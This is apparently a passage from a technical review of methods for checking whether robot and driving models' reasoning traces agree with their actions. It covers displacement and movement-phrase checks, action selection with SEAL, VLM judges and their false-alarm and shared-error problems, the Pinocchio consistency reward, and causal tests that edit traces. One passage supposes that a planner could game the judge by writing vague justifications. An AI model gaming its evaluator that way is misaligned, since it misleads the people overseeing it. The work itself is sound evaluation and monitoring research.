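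Comparing a path's Fréchet and Hausdorff distances can expose a degenerate output. On each of the two test sets that Zhou and colleagues used for image paths, MolmoAct's two distances were identical (0.776 on one set and 0.814 on the other). Paths with a single point would produce this pattern, so the scores may be a poor measure of the longer paths that MolmoAct can generate for the tasks it learned.

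A plan's displacement error from the executed path measures how consistent the plan is with the robot's movement, while its error from a person's demonstration measures how closely it resembles one good solution. If the demonstrator went around the left side of a kettle and the plan goes around the right, the two paths may be 25 cm apart in the middle even though both reach the cup safely. Having several demonstrations helps because the checker can compare the plan with the nearest one.

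A goal test avoids the problem because it checks the final state of the scene. It also catches failures that a path comparison misses. In one simulated run described by Huang and colleagues, a model had to put a sphere in a bin. It brought the gripper within 2.8 mm of the position it had requested above the sphere, so displacement error was low up to the point where the robot needed to be holding the sphere. Four later checks found that the gripper was not holding the sphere, which had shifted from its original place.

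### Checking a statement such as "move left"

Many traces describe the next movement in words instead of points. In the format that Zawalski and colleagues introduced in 2024, these words come from a fixed rule, so a checker can apply the same rule to the robot's later movement:

1. Take the gripper's position and orientation from proprioception when the camera took the image, and again four steps later.
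2. Subtract the first reading from the second, along the robot's own axes.
3. Write down a direction for each axis on which the difference exceeds 0.03, and leave out the others. If nothing exceeds the threshold, write "stop".
4. Compare the result with the phrase in the trace.

The phrase has six slots, one for each kind of movement, and each slot can take either of two directions or stay empty. This gives the 3⁶ = 729 possible phrases.

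Suppose the gripper moves from (0.40, 0.00, 0.20) to (0.41, 0.05, 0.18) in metres, where a larger second number is further left and a larger third number is higher. The differences are 0.01, 0.05 and −0.02. Only the second exceeds the threshold, so the rule produces "move left", and a trace with that phrase passes. An exact comparison would fail a trace with "move left down", even though the gripper did go down by 2 cm. Scoring each slot separately shows that only one slot was wrong, and that it was close to the threshold. As with "left of", a checker can leave a band around the threshold unscored.

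The threshold also gives "stop" an unusual meaning. A gripper that moves 2 cm towards a cup over four steps counts as stopped. Slow movement is common just before a grasp, so a person who reads "stop" in a trace could easily misunderstand it. "Stop" is the most common label in the training data, at 26.9%, followed by "close gripper" at 10.8%.

These frequencies can inflate scores. A program that always answers "stop" would match about 27% of the labels without looking at an image. Scoring each slot separately inflates scores further. According to the published list of frequencies, only about a quarter of the labels contain "left" or "right", so a model that never mentions either would be correct in that slot about three-quarters of the time. A better measure is how often the model gives the correct direction when the gripper did move left or right.

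The four-step window is a problem when a model writes a new trace at every step. By the fourth step, three newer traces may have changed the movement, so the check no longer tests the first phrase alone. The checker could measure only the first step, with a threshold of 0.03/4, or about 0.75 cm, but sensor noise and motor delays matter more over such a short distance. It could also keep the four-step window and score only cases where the phrase stayed the same throughout. This gives cleaner results but leaves out the moments when the robot changed direction.

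### When a mismatch has an innocent cause

A robot may fail to do what its trace describes even when the model chose an action that matches the trace. To find where the mismatch arose, the checker can save the commands the model sends to the arm and compare them with both the trace and the measured movement.

| Text | Command | Measured movement | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | left | Text and movement agree |
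| left | left | none | Something blocked the arm, or the motors lagged |
| left | left | right | Someone pushed the arm, or the checker has an axis reversed |
| left | right | right | The model's action departed from its text |

Only the last row is clear evidence against the model, and even there the checker should first rule out a mix-up between reference frames.

Contact is a common cause of the mismatch in the second row, as when the arm presses against a drawer that sticks or the fingers meet the table sooner than expected. A contact flag or force reading at the time of the mismatch supports this explanation. Contact can also undo a movement that went as planned. In a block-stacking run described by Huang and colleagues, a model tried to carry a block, but the block's height fell back to about 2 cm, and the model spent several more rounds retrieving it.

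The checker should compare each movement with the latest plan that the system had finished before the movement began, because replanning makes older paths irrelevant. RoboTracer, for example, can update its path 1.5 times per second. In one test, the robot had to pick up the rightmost hamburger, and when the hamburgers were rearranged, it went for the one that was now rightmost. Comparing its final movement with the first path would count this sensible correction as an error.

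Some systems also change the plan on purpose before the robot moves. Zhou and colleagues correct the model's paths to satisfy physical constraints, then pass them to a motion planner that smooths the movement and avoids collisions. Any gap between the generated path and the executed one then comes partly from the planner. Saving the corrected path as well lets researchers measure each change separately.

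Someone who applied these explanations after seeing the results could excuse almost any failure. It is safer to set the rules in advance, for example by excusing a mismatch only if a force reading exceeds a chosen value or an object moved while the robot was not touching it. The study should report the mismatch rate both with and without the excused cases. It should also check how often the same conditions occur among the matches. If contact is just as common there, it probably does not explain the mismatches.

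### Choosing the action that fits the plan

Consistency can also be used to filter the robot's actions while it works. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" as the misalignment between a model's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions. In the paper's opening example, a robot has to put soup and butter in a basket. The plan correctly calls for the soup, but the arm grasps the cream cheese. Under the definitions used here, this is a gap in reasoning-action consistency, not in faithfulness.

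The researchers started from π₀, an existing VLA model, and trained it to write three lines before it acts: the full list of steps, the steps already done, and the next step. Gemini generated the training text from videos of demonstrations, and the researchers checked it by hand. A model trained on the smallest of their three datasets always wrote correct plans on familiar tasks. Most failures came from the actions.

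Their method, SEAL, does not retrain the model. For each written step, it works as follows:

1. The model generates ten candidate action sequences for the same step. Each sequence continues until the model is ready to write a new plan.
2. Ten copies of the simulator carry out the sequences in parallel.
3. GPT-4o receives the written step, an image of the scene at the start of the task, and images from two cameras at the end of the sequence. It answers whether the robot has completed the step.
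4. The system executes the first sequence that GPT-4o accepts, without waiting for the others.

The tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, with 50 trials per task. The table gives average success rates for models trained on the largest dataset.

| Test | π₀ without reasoning | With reasoning | With reasoning and SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85% | 89% | 97% |
| Rephrased instructions | 73% | 86% | 95% |
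| Objects described differently | 72% | 81% | 91% |
| Objects added or replaced | 84% | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera view | 28% | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of learned skills | 16% | 38% | 53% |

The gain on familiar tasks may be slightly smaller than it appears, because the paper's scores for the individual tasks average 91% with reasoning alone. Selection helped most under the new camera view, adding 20 points, and on new combinations of skills, adding 15. A rival method that also chose among ten candidates, but by a learned estimate of their value, reached only 16% on the new combinations.

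Selection can't help if none of the candidates works. For models trained on the smallest dataset, SEAL scored 16% on new combinations, slightly below the 18% of the same model without it. Even with the largest dataset, two of the thirteen new combinations stayed at 4%. If a model completes a step in one attempt out of five, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

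$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

If it succeeds in one attempt out of a hundred, the chance is only about 10%.

This calculation also shows why the results are hard to attribute to the plan alone. The same kind of simulator both predicted the outcomes and ran the test, so the predictions were close to perfect. After a success, the system set all ten copies to the successful final state and continued from there, so the robot could in effect try each step up to ten times and keep an attempt that worked. A useful control would give a judge the same simulated attempts and the original instruction, but not the plan. On a real robot, a learned model of the world or a virtual copy of the scene would have to predict the outcomes, and the soft toy results of Liu and colleagues suggest that some predictions would be wrong.

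Wu and colleagues report that GPT-4o also made mistakes, sometimes misjudging contact between the gripper and an object, and that it did worse when objects were hidden. Each query took 7 to 10 seconds, but the queries ran in the background and one sequence covers many steps, so the average time per step rose only from 147 milliseconds with one candidate to 347 with ten.

A later method, *VeriSpace* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), selects actions without using the plan. It uses a model trained to score candidate actions from an image, a depth map and the task instruction, based on whether each action is spatially valid and brings the task closer to completion. Selecting actions this way raised OpenVLA's success rate by 18 percentage points on SIMPLER, a simulated benchmark. If a model told to pick up the soup wrote a plan to pick up the butter, SEAL would favour an action that reaches the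 butter because it fits the plan, while *VeriSpace* should favour one that reaches the soup because it serves the task.

Selecting an action that fits the plan raises consistency but doesn't show that the plan caused the action. Suppose a model's plan has no effect on the actions it generates, and it reaches for the soup or the butter at random. A single attempt matches the plan half the time. With ten attempts, at least one matches 99.9% of the time, and a perfect judge selects a matching one for the system to execute. The robot then almost always does what its trace describes. The plan does affect which attempt the robot executes, because if someone changed "soup" to "butter" in the plan, the judge would select a different one. Anyone testing such a robot for causal dependence should therefore run the test with the selection step both on and off.

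## Using vision-language models to judge claims that cannot be computed

When a simulator stores the relevant facts, a program can settle most claims without a vision-language model. In *ROAM-Bench*, Ran, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested agents that search simulated homes and used the simulator's records to check automatically whether each agent had seen the required objects and rooms. Human reviewers of 200 runs agreed with these checks in 97.4% of the cases they could rate, and with a stricter set in 93.3%.

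Some claims can't be checked by computing the answer from the true state of the scene. For these, a researcher can use a VLM judge, which is a vision-language model used to classify whether a claim fits the images.

| Claim in the trace | Why a program can't settle it | Question for the judge |
|---|---|---|
| The cup is on the plate | The real scene has no stored state, and the only camera doesn't measure depth | Does the cup rest on the plate? |
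| The cloth is draped over the basket | "Draped over" has no agreed formula | Does the cloth hang over the basket's rim? |
| The mug is in the way | Relevance depends on the task | Would the mug obstruct a reach for the cup? |
| The drawer is closed, so open it first | The scene can't show whether one step follows from another | Does the task require an open drawer? |

The last question tests whether the step makes sense, not whether the stated reason influenced the robot's movement.

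### How to ask

Each question should contain a single claim, just as each claim record does. *SimWorlds* (2026), which describes a system that builds 3D scenes from written prompts, has GPT-5.5 give a separate verdict on each object, relation and movement that the prompt mentions. The judge does not assess whether a movement came from a real physics simulation, because vision models are unreliable on this, so a program checks it instead. A robot trace needs the same division of labour, with the judge handling only what a program can't. Here is an example of a question:

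```
IMAGES:      the camera images the robot model received at this step
CLAIM:       The spoon is inside the mug.
DEFINITION:  Part of the spoon is below the mug's rim and within its walls.
ANSWERS:     supported / contradicted / unclear
```

Without the "unclear" option, the judge has to guess when an object is hidden, such as a mug behind a kettle. An object detector can help identify these cases. *Predicting When to Trust Vision-Language Models for Spatial Reasoning* (2026) compares a model's answer with bounding boxes from the detector Grounding DINO and assigns zero confidence if the detector misses either object. A checker could use the same rule to change a verdict to "unclear", then count those claims as unscored when it reports coverage.

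The judge should receive the same images as the robot model. An extra camera may show that the spoon is in the mug, but not whether the robot model had evidence for that claim. If the judge receives fewer images, it may reject a true claim about something that was visible a moment earlier. It is also safer to hide the robot's movement when asking about the scene, because a judge told that the arm moved left may be more likely to accept that the cup was on the left.

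### Comparing the judge with people and known answers

A high rate of agreement with people can mean very little. Suppose people mark 90% of claims as true, and a judge marks 90% as true at random. The two will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. A judge that agrees with people 87% of the time in this example has a kappa of only 0.28. Several people should label each claim independently, because their agreement with each other shows how clear the question is.

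The method in *Journey Before Destination*, by Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), needs no reference answers at all. A judge splits a written chain of reasoning into steps and labels each as perception (a statement about the image) or reasoning. It then decides whether each perception step fits the image. The result is the unfaithful perception rate:

$$\text{UPR} = \frac{\text{perception steps that do not fit the image}}{\text{all perception steps}}.$$

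Under the definitions used here, this measures accuracy, not faithfulness.

Uppaal and colleagues compared four judges with two human annotators on 300 examples. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when ratings match perfectly, and considered values above 0.6 acceptable. The best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, reached 0.93 for identifying perception steps but only 0.69 for deciding whether those steps fit the image. Having the judge describe the image first had raised the score for fit from 0.66 to 0.69, but asking for its reasons as well lowered it to 0.65. The differences between these prompts are small enough that another sample might reverse them.

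The same study reports a much higher score, an F1 of 97.8 out of 100, for detecting unfaithful steps. F1 is high only when a detector finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. But the detector was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its answers were scored against those of Claude 4 Sonnet, so the score measures how closely two related models agree. The comparison with people is better evidence of accuracy.

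Comparing a model's answers with computed truth is a harder test, and a simulator can supply that truth in large amounts. *EmbodimentSemantic* (Jaber, S N and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to list the spatial relations in images from LIBERO and compared the lists with the simulator's geometry. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a mean F1 of 0.57 on images from the fixed camera and 0.38 on images from the wrist camera. Averaged over the models, left and right were the easiest relations, depth was harder, and support and containment were harder still.

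These scores probably understate how well the models would answer single questions. The images were only 128 × 128 pixels, and the models had to list an average of 42 relations per fixed-camera image. The reference also allows only one relation per ordered pair of objects, so if a bowl is both behind a plate and to its left, only the larger offset counts. On easier material, *Lost in Space?* (2026) reports an average of 91.0% for Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a much smaller model, on basic spatial relations in single images. Given this gap, a judge should be tested on the robot's own images and on the types of claim it will score.

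### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate judge can be wrong in most of its alarms if errors are rare. Suppose 5% of claims are false, and a judge has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of false claims) and 90% specificity (it accepts 90% of true ones). Out of 1,000 claims:

- 50 are false, and the judge flags 45 of them.
- 950 are true, and the judge flags 95 of them.

The judge raises 140 alarms, and only 45, or 32%, are right. The general formula, with *q* for the share of false claims, is

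$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times q}{\text{sensitivity} \times q + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - q)}.$$

| False claims | Right alarms at 90% specificity | Right alarms at 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 48% |
| 5% | 32% | 83% |
| 20% | 69% | 96% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |

Sensitivity is 90% throughout the table. When errors are rare, specificity matters most, and a validation set with equal numbers of true and false claims can make a judge look far more reliable than it will be in use.

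The judge's alarm rate also misstates how often the robot model is wrong. In the example, the judge flags 14% of claims, although only 5% are false. If its sensitivity and specificity are known, a researcher can correct the estimate:

$$q = \frac{\text{alarm rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.14 + 0.90 - 1}{0.90 + 0.90 - 1} = 0.05.$$

The correction is sensitive to small errors in the specificity estimate. If the true specificity were 87%, the same alarm rate would mean that only 1.3% of claims were false. Measuring specificity this precisely takes hundreds of true claims with reliable labels.

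A very low alarm rate may mean that the judge is missing errors. Uppaal and colleagues had a model rewrite the steps that a detector flagged. On one set of questions about images, this lowered the UPR from 8.4% to 1.7%, with Claude 3.7 as the detector and Claude 4 as the final judge. With so few alarms, false alarms can't be common, but the figure doesn't show how many errors both Claude models missed. Using a Qwen model as the detector gave a similar UPR of 2.1%, so the improvement doesn't depend on the detector and judge being related. Final-answer accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.7% with the Claude detector but fell to 32.0% with the Qwen one.

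### Does grounding predict performance in new settings?

According to *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, step-by-step checking also predicts how a model copes with unfamiliar situations. The study tested eight models on three benchmarks of video questions, navigation and household tasks. It scored reasoning steps with object detectors and similar tools rather than a VLM judge, and reports a correlation of 0.83 between the share of supported claims and how well performance held up in new settings.

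The design can't separate grounding from general ability, so the better models may simply be better at everything. The 24 data points come from only eight models, so they are not independent. On the video questions, ranking the models by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by grounding, and the published averages for the two have a correlation of about 0.99. Accuracy alone also predicts the drop in new settings, with a correlation of about −0.98.

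The study reports that grounding still matters after controlling for accuracy, with a partial correlation of 0.68. Grounding and accuracy are such similar predictors that this figure depends on tiny differences between a few models. The study also states that whenever two models were within one percentage point in accuracy, the better-grounded one lost less performance, but its tables contradict this. On all three benchmarks, InternVL2-7B was better grounded than Video-LLaVA and less than a point apart from it in accuracy, yet its performance fell further.

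A stronger test would train versions of one model that differ in grounding, then compare them in a new setting. A study of driving models comes close to this.

### Pinocchio's five checks

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* introduces Pinocchio, a model that scores the reasoning of a driving planner. The planner receives a camera view and generates a description of the scene, a justification for its next move, and a manoeuvre from a fixed list, such as "yield" with "lane keeping". It then generates 24 waypoints for the next six seconds. The researchers check five pairs for consistency:

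| Pair | Invented example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Image and description | The description mentions a cyclist who isn't there |
| Description and justification | The description has a green light, and the justification is a red one |
| Justification and manoeuvre | The justification gives reasons to stop, and the manoeuvre is "pass" |
| Manoeuvre and waypoints | The manoeuvre is "stop", and the waypoints speed up |
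| Justification and waypoints | The justification is to slow for a curve, and the speed stays the same |

To train Pinocchio, the researchers assembled 40,000 records in four equal groups. The first group contained reasoning that Gemini wrote for recorded drives, and the second contained the planner's output. In the third, software had swapped one part of each record with the same part of another record, and in the fourth, Gemini had deliberately introduced an error. Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled every record using the camera image, an overhead plot of the waypoints and a speed chart.

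The labelling prompt differs from the advice above in several ways. Gemini gives all its verdicts in one reply and has no "unclear" option, although it can report low confidence. A justification that is too vague to conflict with the waypoints counts as consistent. In place of the second check, Gemini judges whether the justification fits the camera image and must ignore the description, so a justification can contradict the description and still pass.

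Four people labelled 100 of the records to check Gemini's labels. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct on Gemini's labels, with a separate question for each pair, to produce Pinocchio. They tested it on 250 held-out labelled records.

| Pair | Gemini matches the human majority | Kappa, Gemini and majority | Mean kappa between people | Pinocchio's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
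| Image and description | 78 of 90 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Description and justification | 79 of 91 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Justification and manoeuvre | 90 of 95 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Manoeuvre and waypoints | 83 of 94 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Justification and waypoints | 83 of 94 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.90 |

The totals are below 100 because the researchers left out records that split the people two against two. These are likely the hardest cases, so leaving them out makes the judge look more accurate. About half of the 100 records should contain a deliberately introduced error, since the sample came evenly from all four groups. A scene description taken from a different drive is probably easier to reject than a subtle mistake by the planner.

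The study concludes that Gemini's agreement with people on scene descriptions is within the human range. This is true only because the range includes one unusual annotator, whose kappa with each of the others was 0.26 or 0.27. The other three had kappas of 0.64 to 0.73 with each other, and Gemini's kappas with them were slightly lower, at 0.55 to 0.59.

Pinocchio's overall balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.87. The test treated Gemini's verdicts as correct, so this figure measures how well the small model reproduces them, including any mistakes. Pinocchio did worst on the two pairs whose labels depend most on the camera image.

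### Training a planner on the judge's verdicts

The researchers used Pinocchio as a reward in reinforcement learning. For each driving situation, the planner generated 16 outputs, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score combined the trajectory's closeness to a human drive, a bonus for correct formatting, and a consistency term:

$$r_{\text{consistency}} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} \log P_k,$$

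where *P<sub>k</sub>* is Pinocchio's estimated probability that pair *k* is consistent. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the sum is about −0.5. If one falls to 0.01, the sum is about −5.0, so a single clear contradiction outweighs four good scores.

Training used American driving data, and the main test used about 20,000 scenarios from Germany. Gemini judged consistency, and an output passed overall only if it passed every check.

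| Reward used in training | Passed overall | Image and description | Manoeuvre and waypoints | Justification and waypoints | Trajectory error (ADE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.7% | 48.0% | 60.1% | 43.2% | 6.12 |
| Trajectory only | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 59.1% | 4.17 |
| Comparison with reference reasoning | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 64.8% | 4.28 |
| Trajectory and Pinocchio | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% | 71.1% | 4.32 |

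The trajectory reward alone accounts for almost half of the rise from 27.7% to 61.4%. The strongest rival used a small vision-language model without special training as its judge. The judge received the camera image and a reference description, justification, manoeuvre and path, and scored the planner's output from 0 to 5. The rival led by nearly eight points on scene descriptions, the check closest to spatial accuracy. The reference may have helped the judge, but Gemini wrote the reference text, so the rival may also have learned to describe scenes the way Gemini does.

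The base rate of errors changes during this kind of training. Gemini judged 52% of the starting model's scene descriptions to be wrong, and 31% after training with Pinocchio. If Pinocchio's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.81, about 82% of the descriptions it flagged would actually be wrong at the start, and 65% at the end. As the planner improves, a growing share of the penalties falls on accurate descriptions.

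The results provide little evidence that consistency helps a planner adapt to a new country. From the American test to the German test, trajectory error rose by 12% for the planner trained with Pinocchio, 13% for the rival and 11% for the planner trained on trajectory alone.

The researchers expected consistent reasoning to matter more in rare emergencies, so they had Gemini add a hazard, such as a fire, a wrong-way vehicle or a fallen cyclist, to 66 German scenes. Gemini then compared each planner's output before and after the change. To pass overall, a planner's reasoning and waypoints had to respond consistently to the hazard.

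| Model | Reasoning responds | Waypoints respond | Passed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained on trajectory only | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained by comparison with reference reasoning | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The study reports a 1.6-fold overall improvement over Alpamayo, but this is five scenes against three, a difference that could easily be chance. The planner trained with Pinocchio changed its waypoints appropriately in 21 scenes, but its reasoning clearly identified the hazard in only 12. So in at least nine scenes, the planner responded to something its reasoning didn't properly explain. The researchers treat the results as a rough signal, partly because none of the models had trained on AI-generated images.

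### When judge and robot model make the same mistakes

Gemini wrote the reasoning that the planner first learned from, labelled the examples for Pinocchio, added the hazards and judged the final results. This is circular in the same way as using one detector for both the training labels and the reference. If Gemini often mistakes a parked car for a moving one, the final score can count that mistake as correct. The check on 100 records would reveal such an error only if it were common and the people noticed it. The check also came before the planner was trained on Pinocchio's scores, so it can't show whether the planner later learned to produce errors that Gemini misses.

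A planner could also raise its score by being vague, because the prompt accepts a justification that makes no specific claim about movement. For example, it could write "proceeding with care" instead of "slowing to a stop". Counting the specific claims before and after training would reveal this, and people could also score a fresh sample of the trained planner's output.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that text-only judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. They also underrated more accurate models by marking their correct answers as wrong. These biases could distort a comparison between two robot models even if the judge's average accuracy looks good.

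Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two judges each have 90% sensitivity and specificity, and an alarm requires both to flag the claim. If their errors were independent, the share of alarms that are correct in the 5% example would rise from 32% to 81%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

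Choosing judges from different companies may not prevent shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that judges from different companies are about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable, so a stronger judge may still share many of a strong robot model's mistakes. These studies did not test judges on robot images, where shared errors could be more or less common.

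*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends calibrating each model-judge pair against known answers. For a robot, a researcher could run the model in a simulator, collect the false claims it makes on its own, and measure how many the judge catches. If a judge catches 95% of deliberately introduced errors but only 50% of the robot model's own, the formulas above should use 50% as the judge's sensitivity for that model.

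## Testing whether the action depends on the stated claims

The checks described so far don't alter the trace, so a robot that generates a correct box but doesn't use it to choose its action would pass them all. A test of causal dependence changes a claim and reruns the model to check whether the action changes.

### Changing one claim

In the cup trace, the model generates "The cup is to the left of the gripper. Move left." To test whether the robot uses this, someone can proceed as follows:

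1. Save the image, the instruction, the joint readings and the trace at one step.
2. Edit the claim so that it implies a different movement. Here, "left" becomes "right" in both sentences.
3. Give the model the same image and instruction with the edited trace, and have it generate only the action.
4. Measure how far the action has changed in the direction that the edit implies.
5. Repeat the run with the original trace inserted in the same way, with gibberish of the same length, and with no trace.

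If *m* is the gripper's movement and *u* is an arrow of length 1 in the direction the edit implies, the effect of the edit is

$$E = (m_{\text{edited}} - m_{\text{original}}) \cdot u,$$

where $m_{\text{original}}$ is the movement after the tester re-inserts the original trace. This table gives invented results for two robots.

| Trace given to the model | Robot A moves | Robot B moves |
|---|---|---|
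| Original, re-inserted | 5 cm left | 5 cm left |
| "left" changed to "right" | 3 cm right | 2 cm left |
| Gibberish | 4 cm left | 1 cm left |
| No trace | 5 cm left | 3 cm left |

For robot A, the edit shifts the movement 8 cm to the right, while gibberish shifts it by 1 cm and an empty trace not at all, so its action depends on the claim. For robot B, the edit shifts the movement by 3 cm, but gibberish shifts it by 4 cm. Robot B's action changes when its trace is unusual, regardless of the claim about the cup.

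The test needs a control run with the original trace re-inserted unchanged, because the insertion itself can alter the action. If re-inserting the same words moves the gripper by 2 cm, a 2 cm move after an edit is not evidence that the action depends on the edited claim. Models that choose their actions partly at random also need several runs per trace.

An edit to the trace should imply something the robot could do in that scene. With a bowl on each side of the gripper, changing "the left bowl" to "the right bowl" implies a move to the right, but changing "bowl" to the name of an absent object implies no particular movement. An edit can also make the trace contradict itself, for example if the sentence puts the cup on the right while the cup's bounding box is still on the left. A tester can edit the sentence alone to see whether it affects the action, then edit the sentence and the bounding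 box together.

A test over a whole run shows whether the edit affects success, but the direction of the effect is harder to interpret. After the first changed action, the robot is in a different place and receives a different image, so later differences may come from the image instead of the text.

### Stopping the reasoning early

*Fast ECoT* measures dependence without editing any claim. The model generates the first *i* parts of its trace and then has to produce an action immediately. The score, which the paper calls action faithfulness, is the distance between this early action $A_i$ and the action $A$ that follows the full trace:

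$$AF_i = \lVert A_i - A \rVert_1.$$

The distance between the two actions is the sum of the absolute differences between their corresponding numbers. If cutting the reasoning trace off before the list of objects hardly changes the action, the list probably had little influence. A large distance suggests that the missing parts mattered.

The score was notably low when the model generated no reasoning, so the action it chose without a trace was already close to its final one. *Fast ECoT* attributes this to the model's origin in OpenVLA, which learned to act without reasoning. The version that updates its reasoning in the background also generally scored lower, probably because its text was more out of date.

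A changed action is weak evidence on its own, because the score measures the size of the difference between two actions but not its direction. Suppose the final action moves the gripper 2 cm left. An early action that moves it 4 cm left and one that doesn't move it at all both differ from the final action by 2 cm, though only the first moves the gripper left. Stopping early also gives the model an incomplete trace, a format that may not have appeared in its training data. Some of the change could come from this unfamiliar format, as it does for robot B when it receives gibberish.

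### Swapping object names

Two studies have edited the reasoning text of the model introduced in *DeepThinkVLA* (2025). The model writes a free-form trace and then generates a ten-step action chunk. The paper examines whether such reasoning takes part in a robot's decisions or is "mere decoration", and reports 97.0% success on LIBERO.

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) tested whether the model uses the object names in its trace by replacing each name with another and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. Their main experiment used the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal, which differ only in the goal, such as turning on the stove or putting the wine bottle on the rack. All ten start from the same scene, so the robot can't infer the goal from the image. The table gives success rates for all ten tasks (600 episodes per condition) and for three of the tasks.

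| Task | Instruction and trace correct | Names swapped in trace | Names swapped in instruction | Instruction still swapped, correct trace inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 97.3% | 76.5% | 11.5% | 59.3% |
| Turn on the stove | 100.0% | 60.0% | 3.3% | 90.0% |
| Bowl on top of the cabinet | 96.7% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 71.7% |
| Wine bottle on the rack | 91.7% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% |

In the fourth column, both the instruction and the trace are wrong, because the model writes its trace from the wrong instruction. In the last column, only the instruction is wrong.

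The drop from 97.3% to 76.5% alone would not show that the robot follows the names. In an earlier set of runs on the same tasks, swapping names lowered performance by 19.3 percentage points, and replacing the whole trace with random tokens lowered it by 16.5, so both edits might simply have disturbed the model.

The last column is much better evidence, because a disturbance carries no information about which of the ten goals is right. The instruction was wrong and the scene was the same for every task, so only the inserted trace could identify the goal. Success rose from 11.5% to 59.3%.

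The instruction still mattered a great deal. Before running this last condition, Trinh and colleagues predicted that a correct trace would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate. The remaining gap was 38 points, so they rejected the idea that the trace selects the object almost alone. They also rejected the idea that the trace contributes nothing.

Success rates don't show where the robot went when it failed, so the researchers rendered five episodes of the stove task with a swapped trace. In the two failures, the swapped trace named the cream cheese, which was in the scene, and the robot acted on it. One of these traces ended with "Turn the knob on the cream cheese", and the robot never touched the stove's knob. In the three successes, the traces named a basket, a moka pot and milk, none of which were in the scene. Five episodes of one task can only suggest a pattern,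 but a false name could plausibly do the most harm when the robot can find the named object.

The result for spatial words was very different. In the earlier runs, on forty tasks from four LIBERO suites, the researchers reversed words such as left and right, top and bottom, and front and back. The success rate changed by at most about 2.5 points. They suggest that the model gets spatial directions from the image instead of the text.

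This test was limited because the instruction stayed correct throughout and success is a coarse measure that would miss a short detour. LIBERO-Spatial, the suite that should depend most on spatial words, has two identical bowls, and the instruction specifies one by its position. But each task has its own arrangement of objects, so a model could learn which bowl goes with which arrangement without needing the words.

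### Correcting traces during driving

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, asked whether a robot does better when its trace becomes more accurate. Their method, TRUST, leaves the VLA model unchanged and intervenes in the text as the model generates it. A second model receives the camera images and the trace so far, and estimates the probability that the finished trace will be correct. If the probability is too low, TRUST changes the odds of the ten most likely next tokens:

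$$p_{\text{TRUST}}(w) \propto p(w)\, \exp\!\big(\beta\,(g(w) - \bar{g})\big).$$

Here *p*(*w*) is the token's original probability, *g*(*w*) is the second model's score for the trace with that token added, and $\bar{g}$ is the average score of the ten candidates. With β = 10, the value used for manipulation, a token scoring 0.2 above the average has its weight multiplied by e² ≈ 7.4. The second model learned from traces that a VLM judge had labelled correct or incorrect, and Claude Opus 5 judged the results.

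The researchers first applied TRUST to Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model, and the share of correct traces rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. When a different judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored a sample of 100 scenes, the share was lower but rose by a similar amount, from 67.8% to 79.5%.

They then ran 888 simulated drives and reported separately on 300 hard ones, in which the unmodified model had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded route. Collisions on the hard drives fell from 15.33% to 10.67%, or from 46 drives to 32. Over all 888 drives, they fell only from 144 to 136, which is not statistically significant. Collisions on the other 588 drives must therefore have risen slightly, from 98 to 104.

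If some of the hard drives were hard only by chance, the results on them also overstate the method's benefit. The researchers selected these drives because the unmodified model had done badly on them, and a second run of the same model might have done better too. They didn't report such a run, but they did test an alternative in which the model writes four traces and acts on the one that the second model scores highest. This left collisions on the hard drives at 15.33%, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Over all drives, where selection isn't a problem, TRUST significantly reduced the greatest distance from the recorded route, by 5.9% on average.

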